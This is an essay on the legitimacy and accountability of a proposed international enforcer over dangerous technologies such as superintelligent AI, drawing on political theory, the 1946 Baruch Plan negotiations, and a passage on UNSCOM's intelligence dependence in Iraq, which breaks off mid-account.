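# Legitimacy and accountability of a single international body with coercive power over a technology

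## What such a body would do, and what makes its power legitimate

International organisations mostly work by agreement among states, which create them by treaty, send delegates to run them and can usually leave. A few proposals would give one organisation coercive power over a dangerous technology, meaning the ability to make states, firms or people comply through inspection, prohibition, sanctions or force. The United States put the first large proposal of this kind to the United Nations in 1946, for atomic energy. More recent ones concern artificial intelligence, and several aim to prevent or control superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. A 2023 literature review, *International AI Institutions*, sorts 49 proposals for international AI bodies into seven models, which include scientific assessment, joint research and the sharing of benefits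 as well as the enforcement of standards or restrictions.

No existing organisation holds all the powers that the boldest proposals call for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites but has no means of its own to punish a state that cheats. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise war, but it has no army or intelligence service and relies on its members for both. Most designs for a new body copy the IAEA's three organs: a conference of all member states, a small executive council of states that directs the organisation between conferences, and a permanent staff, called the secretariat, under a director-general.

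### Why one enforcer

The case for a single enforcer starts with technologies that would let any one actor cause a global disaster. The least careful actor then sets the level of safety for everyone, whereas climate policy can achieve much of its aim without every country, because warming depends on total emissions. Suppose, for illustration, that ten actors can build such a technology and that each runs an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing the disaster. The chance of at least one disaster within ten years is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A rule that worked perfectly but bound only nine of them would cut this to 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10 per cent. All the remaining risk comes from the tenth actor, so tightening the rule for the other nine cannot lower it further.

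The tenth actor is also likely to press ahead, because a technology with commercial or military value is worth more to its only holder. The other nine know this when they decide whether to honour the rule, so it has to bind everyone, including states that never signed it. The rule also needs verification, meaning inspections or other checks that parties are keeping the agreement, and someone who will act on a breach. If several powers share the task of acting on breaches, each can protect its allies or dispute the evidence against them. Proponents therefore argue for a single body with the authority to decide and the means to enforce its decisions.

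The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the conclusion can be challenged on two grounds. First, a rule can bind everyone without a single enforcer. International law forbids piracy to all, and many national courts can try pirates. A ban on a dangerous technology might work similarly if the major powers agreed on what counts as a breach. Second, the enforcer is itself an actor that could cause a disaster. If a body could disarm any state, there would be a strong incentive to capture it, meaning that one or a few members or interests would control its decisions against its stated purpose, and no outside power would remain to correct it. How the two dangers compare depends on quantities that nobody has measured, in particular how likely a holdout is to cause the disaster and how likely a captured enforcer is to give its power back.

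### Four powers

Coercive power covers several activities, and the controls that suit one of them can be useless for another.

Inspection is the most familiar power such a body would have. Inspectors enter a site, count material or examine machines, and report what they find. The host knows they are there and can object to what they do. The usual model is the IAEA's system of accounting, cameras and visits, which the agency calls safeguards. But inspectors may also learn commercial and military secrets that have no bearing on the treaty, whether at a nuclear plant or a data centre, and an inspector may be working for a government that wants them. Controlling inspection therefore mostly means controlling who picks the sites, who employs the inspectors, and who reads their notes.

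Intelligence gathering happens without the subject's knowledge, through satellite images, intercepted messages, informants and reports from member governments. People who don't know they are being watched cannot complain, and outsiders can rarely audit the sources without exposing them. An international body also starts out dependent on the states that own satellites and listening posts. Those states choose what to hand over, so they influence what the body believes. A body with its own network would avoid this dependence, but it would then hold secrets about all its members.

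The main issues with sanctions (trade bans, frozen assets or, for AI, a cut-off from advanced chips) are proof and even treatment. Officials may sanction a firm or person on evidence that the target cannot see, and states with powerful allies may never be sanctioned.

Force differs from the body's other powers because nobody can reverse it. An official can unfreeze a bank account but can't bring back people killed in an air strike. Any useful check on force therefore has to operate beforehand, which conflicts with the speed that an emergency demands. The source of the troops also matters. Troops on loan from national armies answer to two chains of command, and their governments can recall them. If the body has its own standing force, there is only one chain of command and no member can withdraw the troops. On some views of freedom, even an unused force matters. The philosopher Philip Pettit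 holds that one party dominates another by having an uncontrolled capacity for arbitrary interference, whether or not it ever interferes. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies that test to AI systems that might one day govern people, and the test applies equally well to an armed international body.

Giving all these powers to one body can also remove the checks that separate organisations provide. An inspectorate that finds nothing can weaken a government's case for war, and a court can throw out bad intelligence. A body that collects the evidence, judges it and acts on it may act on a mistake or a lie that no one independent has reviewed.

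### The right to rule

Such a body could be legitimate in two senses. It would be legitimate in the normative sense if it had the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believed that it did. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) draws this distinction and concentrates on the normative sense, but adds that belief matters too, because international institutions need the support of democratic publics to thrive. Belief matters in practice to an enforcer because its inspectors need some cooperation from the people whose sites they visit, and its money and troops come from governments that may face elections.

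Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just, because people disagree about what justice requires, and a world that supported only just institutions would lack the means to become more just. They also reject three simpler standards. The consent of states is not enough, because many consenting governments oppress their own people and have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also let tyrannies veto the legitimacy of valuable institutions. The continuing consent of democratic states counts for more, and they keep it as a strong presumption, but it is also insufficient. A weak democracy may have little real choice about joining an institution, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. They reject global democracy because there is no global public to practise it. Buchanan and Keohane's treatment of consent leaves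 some room for the one-enforcer argument, since on their account an institution designed to restrain unjust wars does not lose its legitimacy just because a democracy waging such a war objects.

Buchanan and Keohane replace these standards with three criteria. One of them, minimal moral acceptability, requires that an institution not persist in serious injustice, above all by violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence. They observe that what these rights require changes with the threats people face, so once a society has police and courts, protecting physical security comes to include due process. If that is correct, a body with policing powers would have to provide due process to be minimally morally acceptable.

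Comparative benefit means that the institution provides goods that people could not otherwise obtain. A feasible alternative would call its legitimacy into question if it did significantly better without grave injustice or an intolerably difficult transition. Advocates of a coercive body therefore have to show that it does better than both weaker arrangements and no arrangement at all.

The remaining criterion is institutional integrity, meaning no gross gap between what an institution professes and what it does. The main example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under supervision to buy food while under sanctions. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and neither the Security Council's overseers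 nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own accountability procedures. Buchanan and Keohane also cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in the 1990s relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An arms or AI inspectorate that was lenient with the friends of its largest funder would fail in the same way, with worse results, because the argument for having it depends on it making no exceptions.

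An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. To apply the criteria, outsiders need to know what goes on inside the institution, and insiders nearly always know more. Buchanan and Keohane compare the outsider to the buyer of a used car. If the seller won't let the buyer bring a mechanic, the buyer can reasonably assume the worst. Likewise, an institution's persistent refusal to release information creates a presumption that it is illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane want information to reach journalists, campaigners and legislatures as well as the officials in charge of oversight. When many outsiders each hold some of the information, the institution's officials cannot predict who will put it together, which gives them a reason to behave well.

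A body that holds intelligence fits Buchanan and Keohane's account of legitimacy worst on openness. It will have good reasons to refuse outside scrutiny, because publishing what its inspectors know would help a cheat work out what they don't know. The account's presumption of openness is rebuttable, so some secrecy is compatible with legitimacy. But someone outside the secretariat then has to review the secret material on the public's behalf, and the value of that review depends mostly on the reviewer's independence.

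Buchanan and Keohane's account is also limited in how far it can support a coercive body. They wrote for institutions that "generally do not wield coercive power", and they contrast their idea of legitimacy with the stronger one that philosophers apply to states, which includes a moral duty to obey, a right to coerce, and a right to keep rivals out of the same territory or field. A sole enforcer would claim all three. Passing their 2006 tests is therefore a minimum for it, and something closer to the standard for states seems appropriate.

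The other feature is an escape clause, under which an institution may fail one or two criteria and remain legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, if life without any institution would be sufficiently grim, and if it has the resources and political will to correct its failings. Someone who thinks the alternative is human extinction will believe that almost any design meets the second condition, so only the other two can limit which designs are acceptable. The third is harder to meet, because a body that has disarmed everyone else will correct itself only if its own structure compels it to.

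### Answering to whom

Legitimacy concerns the right to hold power, while accountability lets others hold a body to standards, obtain information about its conduct and penalize it after it has acted. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish accountability from checks and balances, which work in advance by requiring several parties to agree. In the United States, the president's veto is a check and impeachment is a form of accountability. The prospect of punishment can deter, but punishment itself comes only after the act, so accountability alone is a poor control on force.

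They also don't count plain coercion as accountability. A state that bombs another may say it is holding that state to account, but without standards and an authority that both sides recognise, it is only applying pressure. The same would be true of an enforcer acting against a country that had never accepted its rules. Its action might be justified, but only on grounds other than accountability.

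Grant and Keohane set out two models of who is entitled to judge power-holders. In the participation model, power-holders answer to the people their actions affect. In the delegation model, they answer to those who entrusted them with power. National elections satisfy both, because voters choose their governments and also live under them. Internationally, the people affected and those who delegate power are different groups, as Grant and Keohane show with the World Bank. Its chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign after severely antagonising the US government, which is appropriate if the Bank answers to the states that fund it. Yet the Bank also speaks of empowering the poor, who have no comparable power over it. The divide would be sharper for a coercive body. Its founding states would delegate the power, but the people affected would include engineers whose work it had banned and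 whole populations under sanctions, many of them in countries that had no part in designing it.

The delegation model can treat inspectors as either agents or trustees. In a principal–agent relationship, officials must follow the instructions of those who appointed them, and any departure is a failure. Trustees have duties and are expected to use their own judgement in carrying them out. Judges are the standard example, since their duties include resisting the wishes of the people who appointed them when the law requires it. The head of an inspectorate looks much more like a judge than an employee. If powerful members wanted a finding of guilt that the evidence did not support, a faithful trustee would refuse to supply it, even though a faithful agent would comply.

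Grant and Keohane then list the mechanisms that actually operate in world politics.

| Mechanism | Who can impose it | Typical penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation, on their subordinates | Damage to a career |
| Supervisory | States, on an organisation and its head | Limits on action, loss of office |
| Fiscal | Funders | A smaller budget |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from narrower authority to criminal punishment |
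| Market | Investors and consumers | Dearer capital, or none |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | Loss of cooperation |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Loss of prestige |

In *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003), Keohane listed eight accountability mechanisms found in democratic societies. The later list omits elections as irrelevant to present global institutions.

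A sole enforcer would escape several forms of accountability. Markets would have little influence over it because it sells nothing and need not borrow. It would have no peers to judge it, and its public reputation would depend on what the public could find out. Courts could do more, but international organisations and their staff are commonly immune from being sued or tried in national courts, and few international courts have powers of judicial review, which would let them examine and annul a decision. The remaining forms are hierarchy, which makes staff answerable to the body's own head, and supervision and funding, which make the body answerable to the states that sit on its council and pay its bills.

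Grant and Keohane find much the same pattern in existing organisations. Contrary to a common complaint, they conclude that bodies such as the World Bank and the IMF are among the more accountable holders of power in world politics, more so than many firms, campaign groups or undemocratic states. But these bodies answer chiefly to powerful governments, and small, poor countries and their publics lack the means to hold anyone to account consistently. The most powerful states face little beyond criticism from other states and damage to their reputation, which did not stop the United States from invading Iraq in 2003. If this pattern carried over to a body that could gather intelligence and use force, abuse by a few strong members against the rest would be considerably more likely than rule by officials who had escaped the members' control. Rule by such officials could become the more likely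 abuse if the body were richly funded and had its own troops and satellites.

### Can voters control it?

Most people who dislike the idea of powerful international bodies object that nobody elected them. The best-known scholarly version of this objection is the political scientist Robert Dahl's *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), which argues that these organizations are not democracies and probably cannot be.

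Even in established democracies, Dahl notes, citizens find it "notoriously difficult" to exercise direct control over key decisions in foreign affairs. An international organisation adds more steps between voters and decisions. Voters choose a legislature or a president, the government appoints a minister, and the minister instructs a delegate, who bargains with others on a council. The council then issues a mandate to a secretariat, where an official unknown to voters decides how to apply it. There is discretion at each step. Buchanan and Keohane, who accept this part of the case, say that at some point along such a chain the popular will has only nominal influence on the use of power. Within a country, Dahl argues, competition between parties and candidates gives citizens information and a choice. Public debate of that quality at the international level would require an equivalent contest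 for international office, but the size of the constituency and the variety of its interests would make such a contest difficult to create. So there are no good grounds for expecting citizens to gain as much control over international decisions as they have over national ones.

The economist James Tobin, in *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, printed in the same 1999 volume, found the pessimism convincing and added a puzzle about membership. An international organisation's members are states of very different sizes, and usually not all are democracies, so it is unclear what governing it democratically would mean. With one vote per state, an Icelander would have more than three thousand times the voting weight of an Indian. Votes in proportion to population would give a large share to governments that do not let their own people vote freely.

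By Dahl's argument, such organisations cannot claim authority on the grounds that the people chose them to act, but it does not follow that they should not exist.

Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, answers that such critics apply the wrong standard, because no real democracy comes close to constant popular control. Citizens have limited time and ignore most issues, so democracies hand many decisions to people whom voters do not directly control, such as judges and central bankers. They do so to obtain expertise, to protect minorities from majorities, and to stop narrow interests from capturing policy at the expense of a diffuse public. An international body therefore deserves the benefit of the doubt if it performs about as well as the national institutions it partly replaces.

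Moravcsik's test case is the European Union, and his evidence is mostly about how little it can do alone. At the time he wrote, the EU could tax no more than about 1.3 per cent of GDP. It employed about one-fortieth as many people as the comparable civilian part of the US federal government, and it left most implementation to national administrations. Ordinary legislation needed between 70 and 100 per cent of the weighted votes of member governments, and changes to the founding treaty needed all of them. With hundreds of parliamentarians and thousands of national officials involved, nobody could monopolise information. Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, object that the EU still lacks what even the thinnest theory of democracy requires, an open contest over who leads and what policy to follow. Their objection challenges the EU's claim to be democratic more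 than it challenges Moravcsik's claim that the EU is under control.

That claim does not apply easily to an enforcer. Moravcsik writes that the EU, to a first approximation, "does not tax, spend, implement, or coerce", and that it has no police, no military force and no significant capacity to investigate. A body built to inspect and punish would have the capacities whose absence reassured him. A narrow mandate would help only somewhat, because inspectors who may search any large data centre for one forbidden activity would also see everything else in the building. Supermajority requirements would still restrain slow decisions, such as rewriting the body's rules, but they would be the first thing its officers asked to suspend in an emergency. Secrecy would also restore the monopoly of information.

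Moravcsik's own method leads to the same result. He asks whether established democracies insulate a comparable function from politics. They insulate adjudication, prosecution and technical administration, so an independent inspectorate or tribunal passes his test. But they normally keep armies and intelligence services under elected leaders, with legislatures controlling the money, and few people would think it legitimate for a general to be as independent as a central banker.

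Moravcsik points out that states can withdraw from an organisation they find worse than the alternatives, which limits how far anyone can push them. A sole enforcer cannot offer that protection without defeating its own purpose, since a state that leaves becomes the tenth actor in the arithmetic above. Moravcsik himself doubts that his favourable verdict on the EU extends to international organisations in general. He says it depends on member states that remain influential, democratic and technically competent, and a body whose founders included China, Russia or both would not meet the democratic condition. The only part of his reply that still holds is that member states can be an effective check, and it holds only to the extent that they keep real powers over the body and that those powers do not all belong to the same two or three governments.

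### Five questions for any design

Charters tend to promise impartiality and oversight in general terms. The arguments above direct attention to five more specific matters.

1. **Who appoints and removes its head?** The director-general signs the reports on which sanctions or force may follow. If one member can arrange a dismissal, the head has a strong reason to act as that member's agent. If nobody can, the head answers to no one.

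2. **Who can block it?** A veto is the power of one member to block a decision that the others support. It protects the holder from abuse, and it also exempts the holder, and probably its allies, from the rule. Without a veto the strongest states may decline to join, and their membership is what gives the body its reach.

3. **Who holds its intelligence?** This covers the supply of information as well as its custody: which governments provide it, who can test it before the body acts, and whether anything that inspectors collect travels back to a member's own services.

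4. **Who commands its force?** The answer has to name the person who gives the order, the people who must agree first, and whether a national government can refuse to let its troops take part.

5. **Where can an injured party complain?** States may have a seat on the council, but a firm, a prisoner or a bereaved family does not. For them it matters whether some court or tribunal can hear the case despite the body's immunity, see the secret evidence, and order the body to stop or to pay.

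## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution, which created a UN Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose how to control atomic energy and remove atomic weapons from national armaments. The United States was then the only country with the bomb. Dean Acheson, its under secretary of state, led a committee that appointed five consultants to work out a proposal. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power and dam-building agency, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their proposal in March. Historians usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

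### Why inspectors would not be enough

Most people who had thought about the problem favoured a treaty banning atomic weapons, with inspectors to detect violations. The consultants also began with this idea but unanimously abandoned it. Their first difficulty was that peaceful and weapons programmes share most of their steps. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for bombs, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended to do with the plutonium.

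An inspector would also need to understand the plant as well as its operators did. Barnard and colleagues thought that a body which only policed other people's work would fall behind the science and fail to recognise a new kind of factory. Good scientists would not want the job. By one estimate, guarding a single uranium enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check on individuals as well as on accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists, probably including students, worked. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone else.

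The Acheson-Lilienthal Report treated rivalry between nations as the main danger. If every major power ran plants that it could convert to making bombs, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion alone would give each a reason to cheat first.

### An authority that owned the uranium

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. For anyone else these activities would be illegal, whatever their purpose. An inspector who found a national uranium mine would not have to establish what the ore was for, because the mine itself would be a violation. Uranium suited the scheme because no chain reaction could start without it and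 rich deposits were known in relatively few places.

Nations and firms would keep the safer work under licence, including medical tracers and small research reactors. They could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, with additives that made it hard to use in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one such reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

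The consultants relied mainly on geography to prevent abuse. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend a plant against its host country, and they expected any UN guard to be little more than a token. Spreading the plants would have protected the countries that hosted them much better than those that did not. It would also have offered little protection against someone who captured the Authority's management. The Authority's staff would have known more about bomb design than anyone else, because the consultants wanted the Authority to be the first to discover new dangers.

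Barnard and colleagues suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the Authority in a role somewhat like that of the US Congress's budget and investigating committees. If the Authority suspected illegal work at a site it had no right to enter, it might have to present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the country to admit inspectors. This procedure, which resembles a search warrant, is the most specific safeguard in the report. The consultants thought it too early to settle the rest of the organisation, so they left open who would choose its head and how its overseers would vote.

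### Baruch's additions

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, kept most of the consultants' design but said much more about punishment. He wanted penalties fixed in advance for five offences:

- possessing or using a bomb
- possessing or separating material fit for one
- seizing the Authority's property
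- wilfully obstructing its work
- running a dangerous project without its licence

He also suggested that individuals could be liable, as at the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders.

Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto sanctions or the use of force. Baruch wanted them to give up that power for atomic energy alone, so that none of them could use it to protect a violator. One of his reasons was that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave no time for a long debate.

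His third addition was that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Barnard and colleagues had left the timing to negotiation, but they had reassured American readers that the United States would keep bomb-making facilities on its soil throughout the transition and would be well placed if the plan broke down.

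Neither Acheson nor Lilienthal accepted Baruch's changes. In his 1969 memoir, *Present at the Creation*, Acheson wrote that the language on swift and sure punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance. The consultants had relied on early warning, which would give other countries time to respond as they saw fit. Baruch promised a penalty, but he named no force that could impose one on a great power, and trying to impose one would have meant war. He also did not repeat the suggestion that a court should approve searches.

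### The Soviet objections

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing his own treaty. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of his speech, the treaty's parties would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations.

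Each government therefore wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. If the ban came first, the United States would lose its bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories. If controls came first, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. According to the UN's *Security Council Official Records, Second Year, No. 14* (1947), Gromyko complained that the American plan was one-sided and tended to secure a monopoly for one country. He said that governments had banned poison gas and could ban a weapon designed to kill civilians in large cities just as promptly. But the gas ban had no inspectors, and a few hidden bombs would matter far more than a few hidden gas shells.

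Soviet officials also treated inspection as a cover for espionage, and the consultants' own timetable lends this some support. The Authority's first major task was to be a worldwide survey of uranium and thorium, with a continuing right to return to any region. American war planners had poor information about the Soviet interior, so anything the surveyors learned about mines, railways and factories would have been useful for choosing targets while the United States still had its bombs. But a survey that avoided sensitive regions would have been useless, and Gromyko's alternative was weak on this point. In July 1946 he told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the only guarantee was cooperation among nations, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

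The objection about economic control was stronger. The Soviet state planned its whole economy, and the Authority would have been a large foreign-run enterprise inside it. Barnard and colleagues expected the Authority to generate about half of all atomic power if the industry grew large. They conceded that the Authority would face very difficult questions about which mines to work, where to build plants and what to do with the electricity within a national economy. These decisions call for judgement, so it would be hard to prove that a biased one broke a rule.

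On 5 March 1947, Gromyko connected this to voting in *Statement by the Soviet Representative on the Security Council (Gromyko)* (1947). He said the Soviet people could not rely on the goodwill of the majority in the control body, and the Soviet Union would not let the body decide the fate of its economy. In June his government proposed a weaker system, in which states would keep their own plants, inspectors would visit periodically, and the Security Council would deal with violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency later adopted a similar division of labour. In a 1947 address to the General Assembly, catalogued as *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the Soviet delegate blamed the United States above all for blocking it.

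### Counting the votes

Gromyko's claim about a hostile majority can be checked against the Commission's vote of 30 December 1946. The Commission, made up of the Security Council's eleven members plus Canada, adopted a report that followed the American plan, including the ban on vetoes over punishment. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) lists the ten in favour as the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

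Nobody had yet fixed a voting rule for the Authority, so it is worth trying several on these twelve countries.

| Votes needed out of 12 | Members who must withhold support to block | Extra members the Soviet Union and Poland would need |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (simple majority) | 6 | 4 |
| 8 (two-thirds) | 5 | 3 |
| 9 (three-quarters) | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 0 |

Even a three-quarters rule would not have protected them. Only a rule requiring eleven of twelve votes would have done so, and it would also have let the United States and any one ally block any decision.

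Votes taken after the Commission's membership changed are better evidence of a standing majority than one lopsided vote, which may only show that the losers had the worse argument. Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands left the Commission the next day, and Belgium, Colombia and Syria replaced them. The Commission adopted its second report in September 1947 by ten votes to one, with Poland abstaining, and its third in May 1948 by nine to two. In June 1948 the Security Council also voted nine to two to approve the reports, and only the Soviet Union's veto stopped it. The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 22 June 1948* (1948), adopted by nine votes to none with two abstentions, then merely passed the reports on to the Assembly. The full Assembly divided in a similar way. A later UN Security Council record gives the vote on a disarmament resolution of November 1948 as 43 to 6 with one abstention,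 and identifies the six as the Soviet Union and its usual associates. Eleven of the 43 would have had to switch sides to prevent a two-thirds majority.

So the Soviet Union was right to expect to lose most votes. Whether it would have lost them unfairly depends on what was being voted on. A delegate from Brazil might well report honestly on whether a hidden reactor existed, because other scientists could examine the physical evidence. The same delegate could much more easily have favoured Washington when choosing where to build a power plant. The fear of a standing majority was therefore most reasonable for the Authority's economic powers and least reasonable for simple findings of fact.

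The ten votes are also poor evidence that these countries consented to be ruled. By the time of the vote, few people expected the plan to come into force, so a country risked very little by supporting it. In January 1947, nine days after Britain voted for the plan, a secret committee of British ministers decided to build a British bomb. Congress had cut off Britain's access to American atomic research the previous summer.

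The United States also lost its dependable majority in the UN as former colonies joined, and in 1970 it cast its first veto in the Security Council. An Authority without vetoes might eventually have alarmed the United States as well, but the Soviet Union could hardly have been expected to wait about 25 years for the votes to shift.

### Judging one's own case

Baruch replied that only a would-be violator needed a veto. Gromyko called this "light-minded", but there is a serious argument for it, because a permanent member caught building bombs could veto its own punishment. The UN Charter already applied part of this principle by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council voted on a peaceful settlement, but it did not require abstention when the Council voted on sanctions or force.

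The two sides were closer on routine matters than their speeches suggested. According to Kihss, Gromyko accepted that inspectors could work under rules that allowed majority decisions, which Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov had already endorsed. They still disagreed about whether the veto should apply to punishment. Baruch's reply on this point is incomplete, because an innocent country that expects a biased verdict also wants a veto. The Soviet Union would have lost more by giving up the veto, since the United States could nearly always find enough votes to block a decision without it.

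No voting rule could satisfy two hostile blocs of unequal size. Any rule would either let the larger bloc punish the smaller one against its will or let the smaller one block punishment even when it was guilty. The same choice arises in draft AI treaties that depend on the United States and China. An independent tribunal could have eased the problem by establishing the facts, leaving politicians to decide only the response. The consultants' idea of court-approved searches was a step in that direction, but the negotiators never developed it into a compromise.

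The veto over punishment may also have mattered less than either side claimed. The Commission recognised in its report that a grave violation might give other countries a right of self-defence, which no veto could remove. The United States could still have gone to war after a Soviet veto, but without the UN's approval. In March 1947, the UN Security Council's *Resolution Concerning the First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1947) made compromise harder by treating agreement on any part of the plan as preliminary until states had accepted the whole.

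### Einstein and the Soviet scientists

Albert Einstein wanted to go further than Baruch. In a magazine interview in November 1945, he proposed a world government with power over all military matters and the right to intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority. He said he feared it might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. In October 1947, in an open letter to the General Assembly, he called for the Assembly to have authority over the Security Council and for citizens to elect its delegates directly. If the Soviet Union refused to join, he wrote, the other countries should form a partial world government without it and let it join later.

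Four prominent Soviet scientists, Sergei Vavilov, Abram Ioffe, Nikolai Semyonov and Alexander Frumkin, replied in a letter in the Moscow magazine *New Times* that November. They praised Einstein's motives but argued that world government would be a cover for the world supremacy of capitalist monopolies. They said direct elections would not prevent this because money decided elections in capitalist countries and colonial peoples were not free to choose. They added that the Soviet people had fought off foreign armies to keep their independence and would not now give it away. In Marxist language, they were arguing that powerful interests would capture a world government. No Soviet scientist could have published a different view under Stalin, so the letter is evidence of official policy but weak evidence of what its signatories believed.

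Einstein replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 1948. He agreed that Soviet suspicion of the outside world had historical causes, and that every government has a tendency to become a tyranny. He wrote that a balance between the government and the will of the people prevents this in a healthy nation, and that the danger is greatest where a government controls the armed forces, education, information and each citizen's livelihood. He meant the Soviet Union, but a world government that gained similar powers would be open to the same charge. He also found it odd that people who hated anarchy in economics defended it between nations.

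Einstein's final argument was that avoiding total destruction had to take priority over every other aim. Like Buchanan and Keohane's escape clause for grim circumstances, this gives a reason to accept the risk of tyranny without reducing that risk. He relied on elections to reduce it, but didn't explain how voters would remove a world government that had the only army and refused to leave. The Soviet scientists had no better answer to his main question, which was how fully sovereign states would avoid an atomic war.

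### Why the plan failed

There is strong evidence that Stalin intended to have the bomb whatever the UN offered. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had set up a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and almost ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the Commission voted, and the first Soviet bomb test followed in August 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

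American intentions were also doubtful. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the Commission was meeting, and kept producing more. Historians including David Painter and Melvyn Leffler have questioned whether the Baruch Plan was a genuine attempt at agreement. In a 1974 article on the negotiations, Barton Bernstein concluded that neither power would take the risks the other required. Even a signed treaty would have needed approval by two-thirds of the US Senate.

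The debate after the Soviet test gives a rough check on how much the order of the steps mattered. Once both sides had bombs, a US delegate could tell the UN General Assembly that nuclear fuel would leave American and Soviet weapons at exactly the same moment. That answered one of Gromyko's main complaints, but the two sides still did not agree. However, the United States continued to insist that an international agency run the dangerous plants, and the Soviet Union still had few friends in the UN, so the objections about economic control and the standing majority remained.

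The Soviet wish for a bomb was probably enough by itself to defeat the plan. The doubts about legitimacy were still sound, and would have given even a Soviet government with no interest in a bomb good reason to refuse this version. They also made refusal easier to defend in public. It is hard to know how much they mattered beyond that, because the United States never offered an Authority with narrower economic powers and an independent court. Such an offer might have shown whether the Soviet government objected to that particular body or to any control at all.

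## How American intelligence used the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq

Soviet officials in the 1940s called inspection a cover for espionage, but the atomic authority was never created, so nobody could test the charge. The UN's inspections in Iraq tested it in the 1990s. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. The resolution gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and the rest to a new UN Special Commission, known as UNSCOM. Until Iraq complied, no state could buy its oil.

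Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that the inspectors could go anywhere, ask to see anyone, check Iraq's statements with its foreign suppliers and receive information from national intelligence services. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's second chairman, called such powers "almost draconian" in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, an interview with Scoblic (1999).

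### An inspectorate on loan

UNSCOM began with no staff, so it asked governments to lend it experts. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reports that more than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years. The Security Council expected Iraq to declare its weapons and the inspectors to finish quickly. But Iraq hid its entire biological programme until 1995, and UNSCOM had to search for hidden weapons.

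UNSCOM needed intelligence but never had an intelligence section of its own, TIME reported in January 1999. It did have a small unit for assessing information, which Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, helped set up in 1991. The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane and its crew, but Ritter said in Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved* that the UN had no photo interpreters, and that people who read U-2 film for a living work for intelligence services.

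When Ritter found the American analysis inadequate, he took the film to Israel, with Washington's permission. He later said that without Israel's help UNSCOM would have run out of information by the end of 1995. Israel got access to American photographs in return. The arrangement made UNSCOM less dependent on the United States, but UNSCOM now relied on a state that Iraq regarded as an enemy, and it had to keep the arrangement secret.

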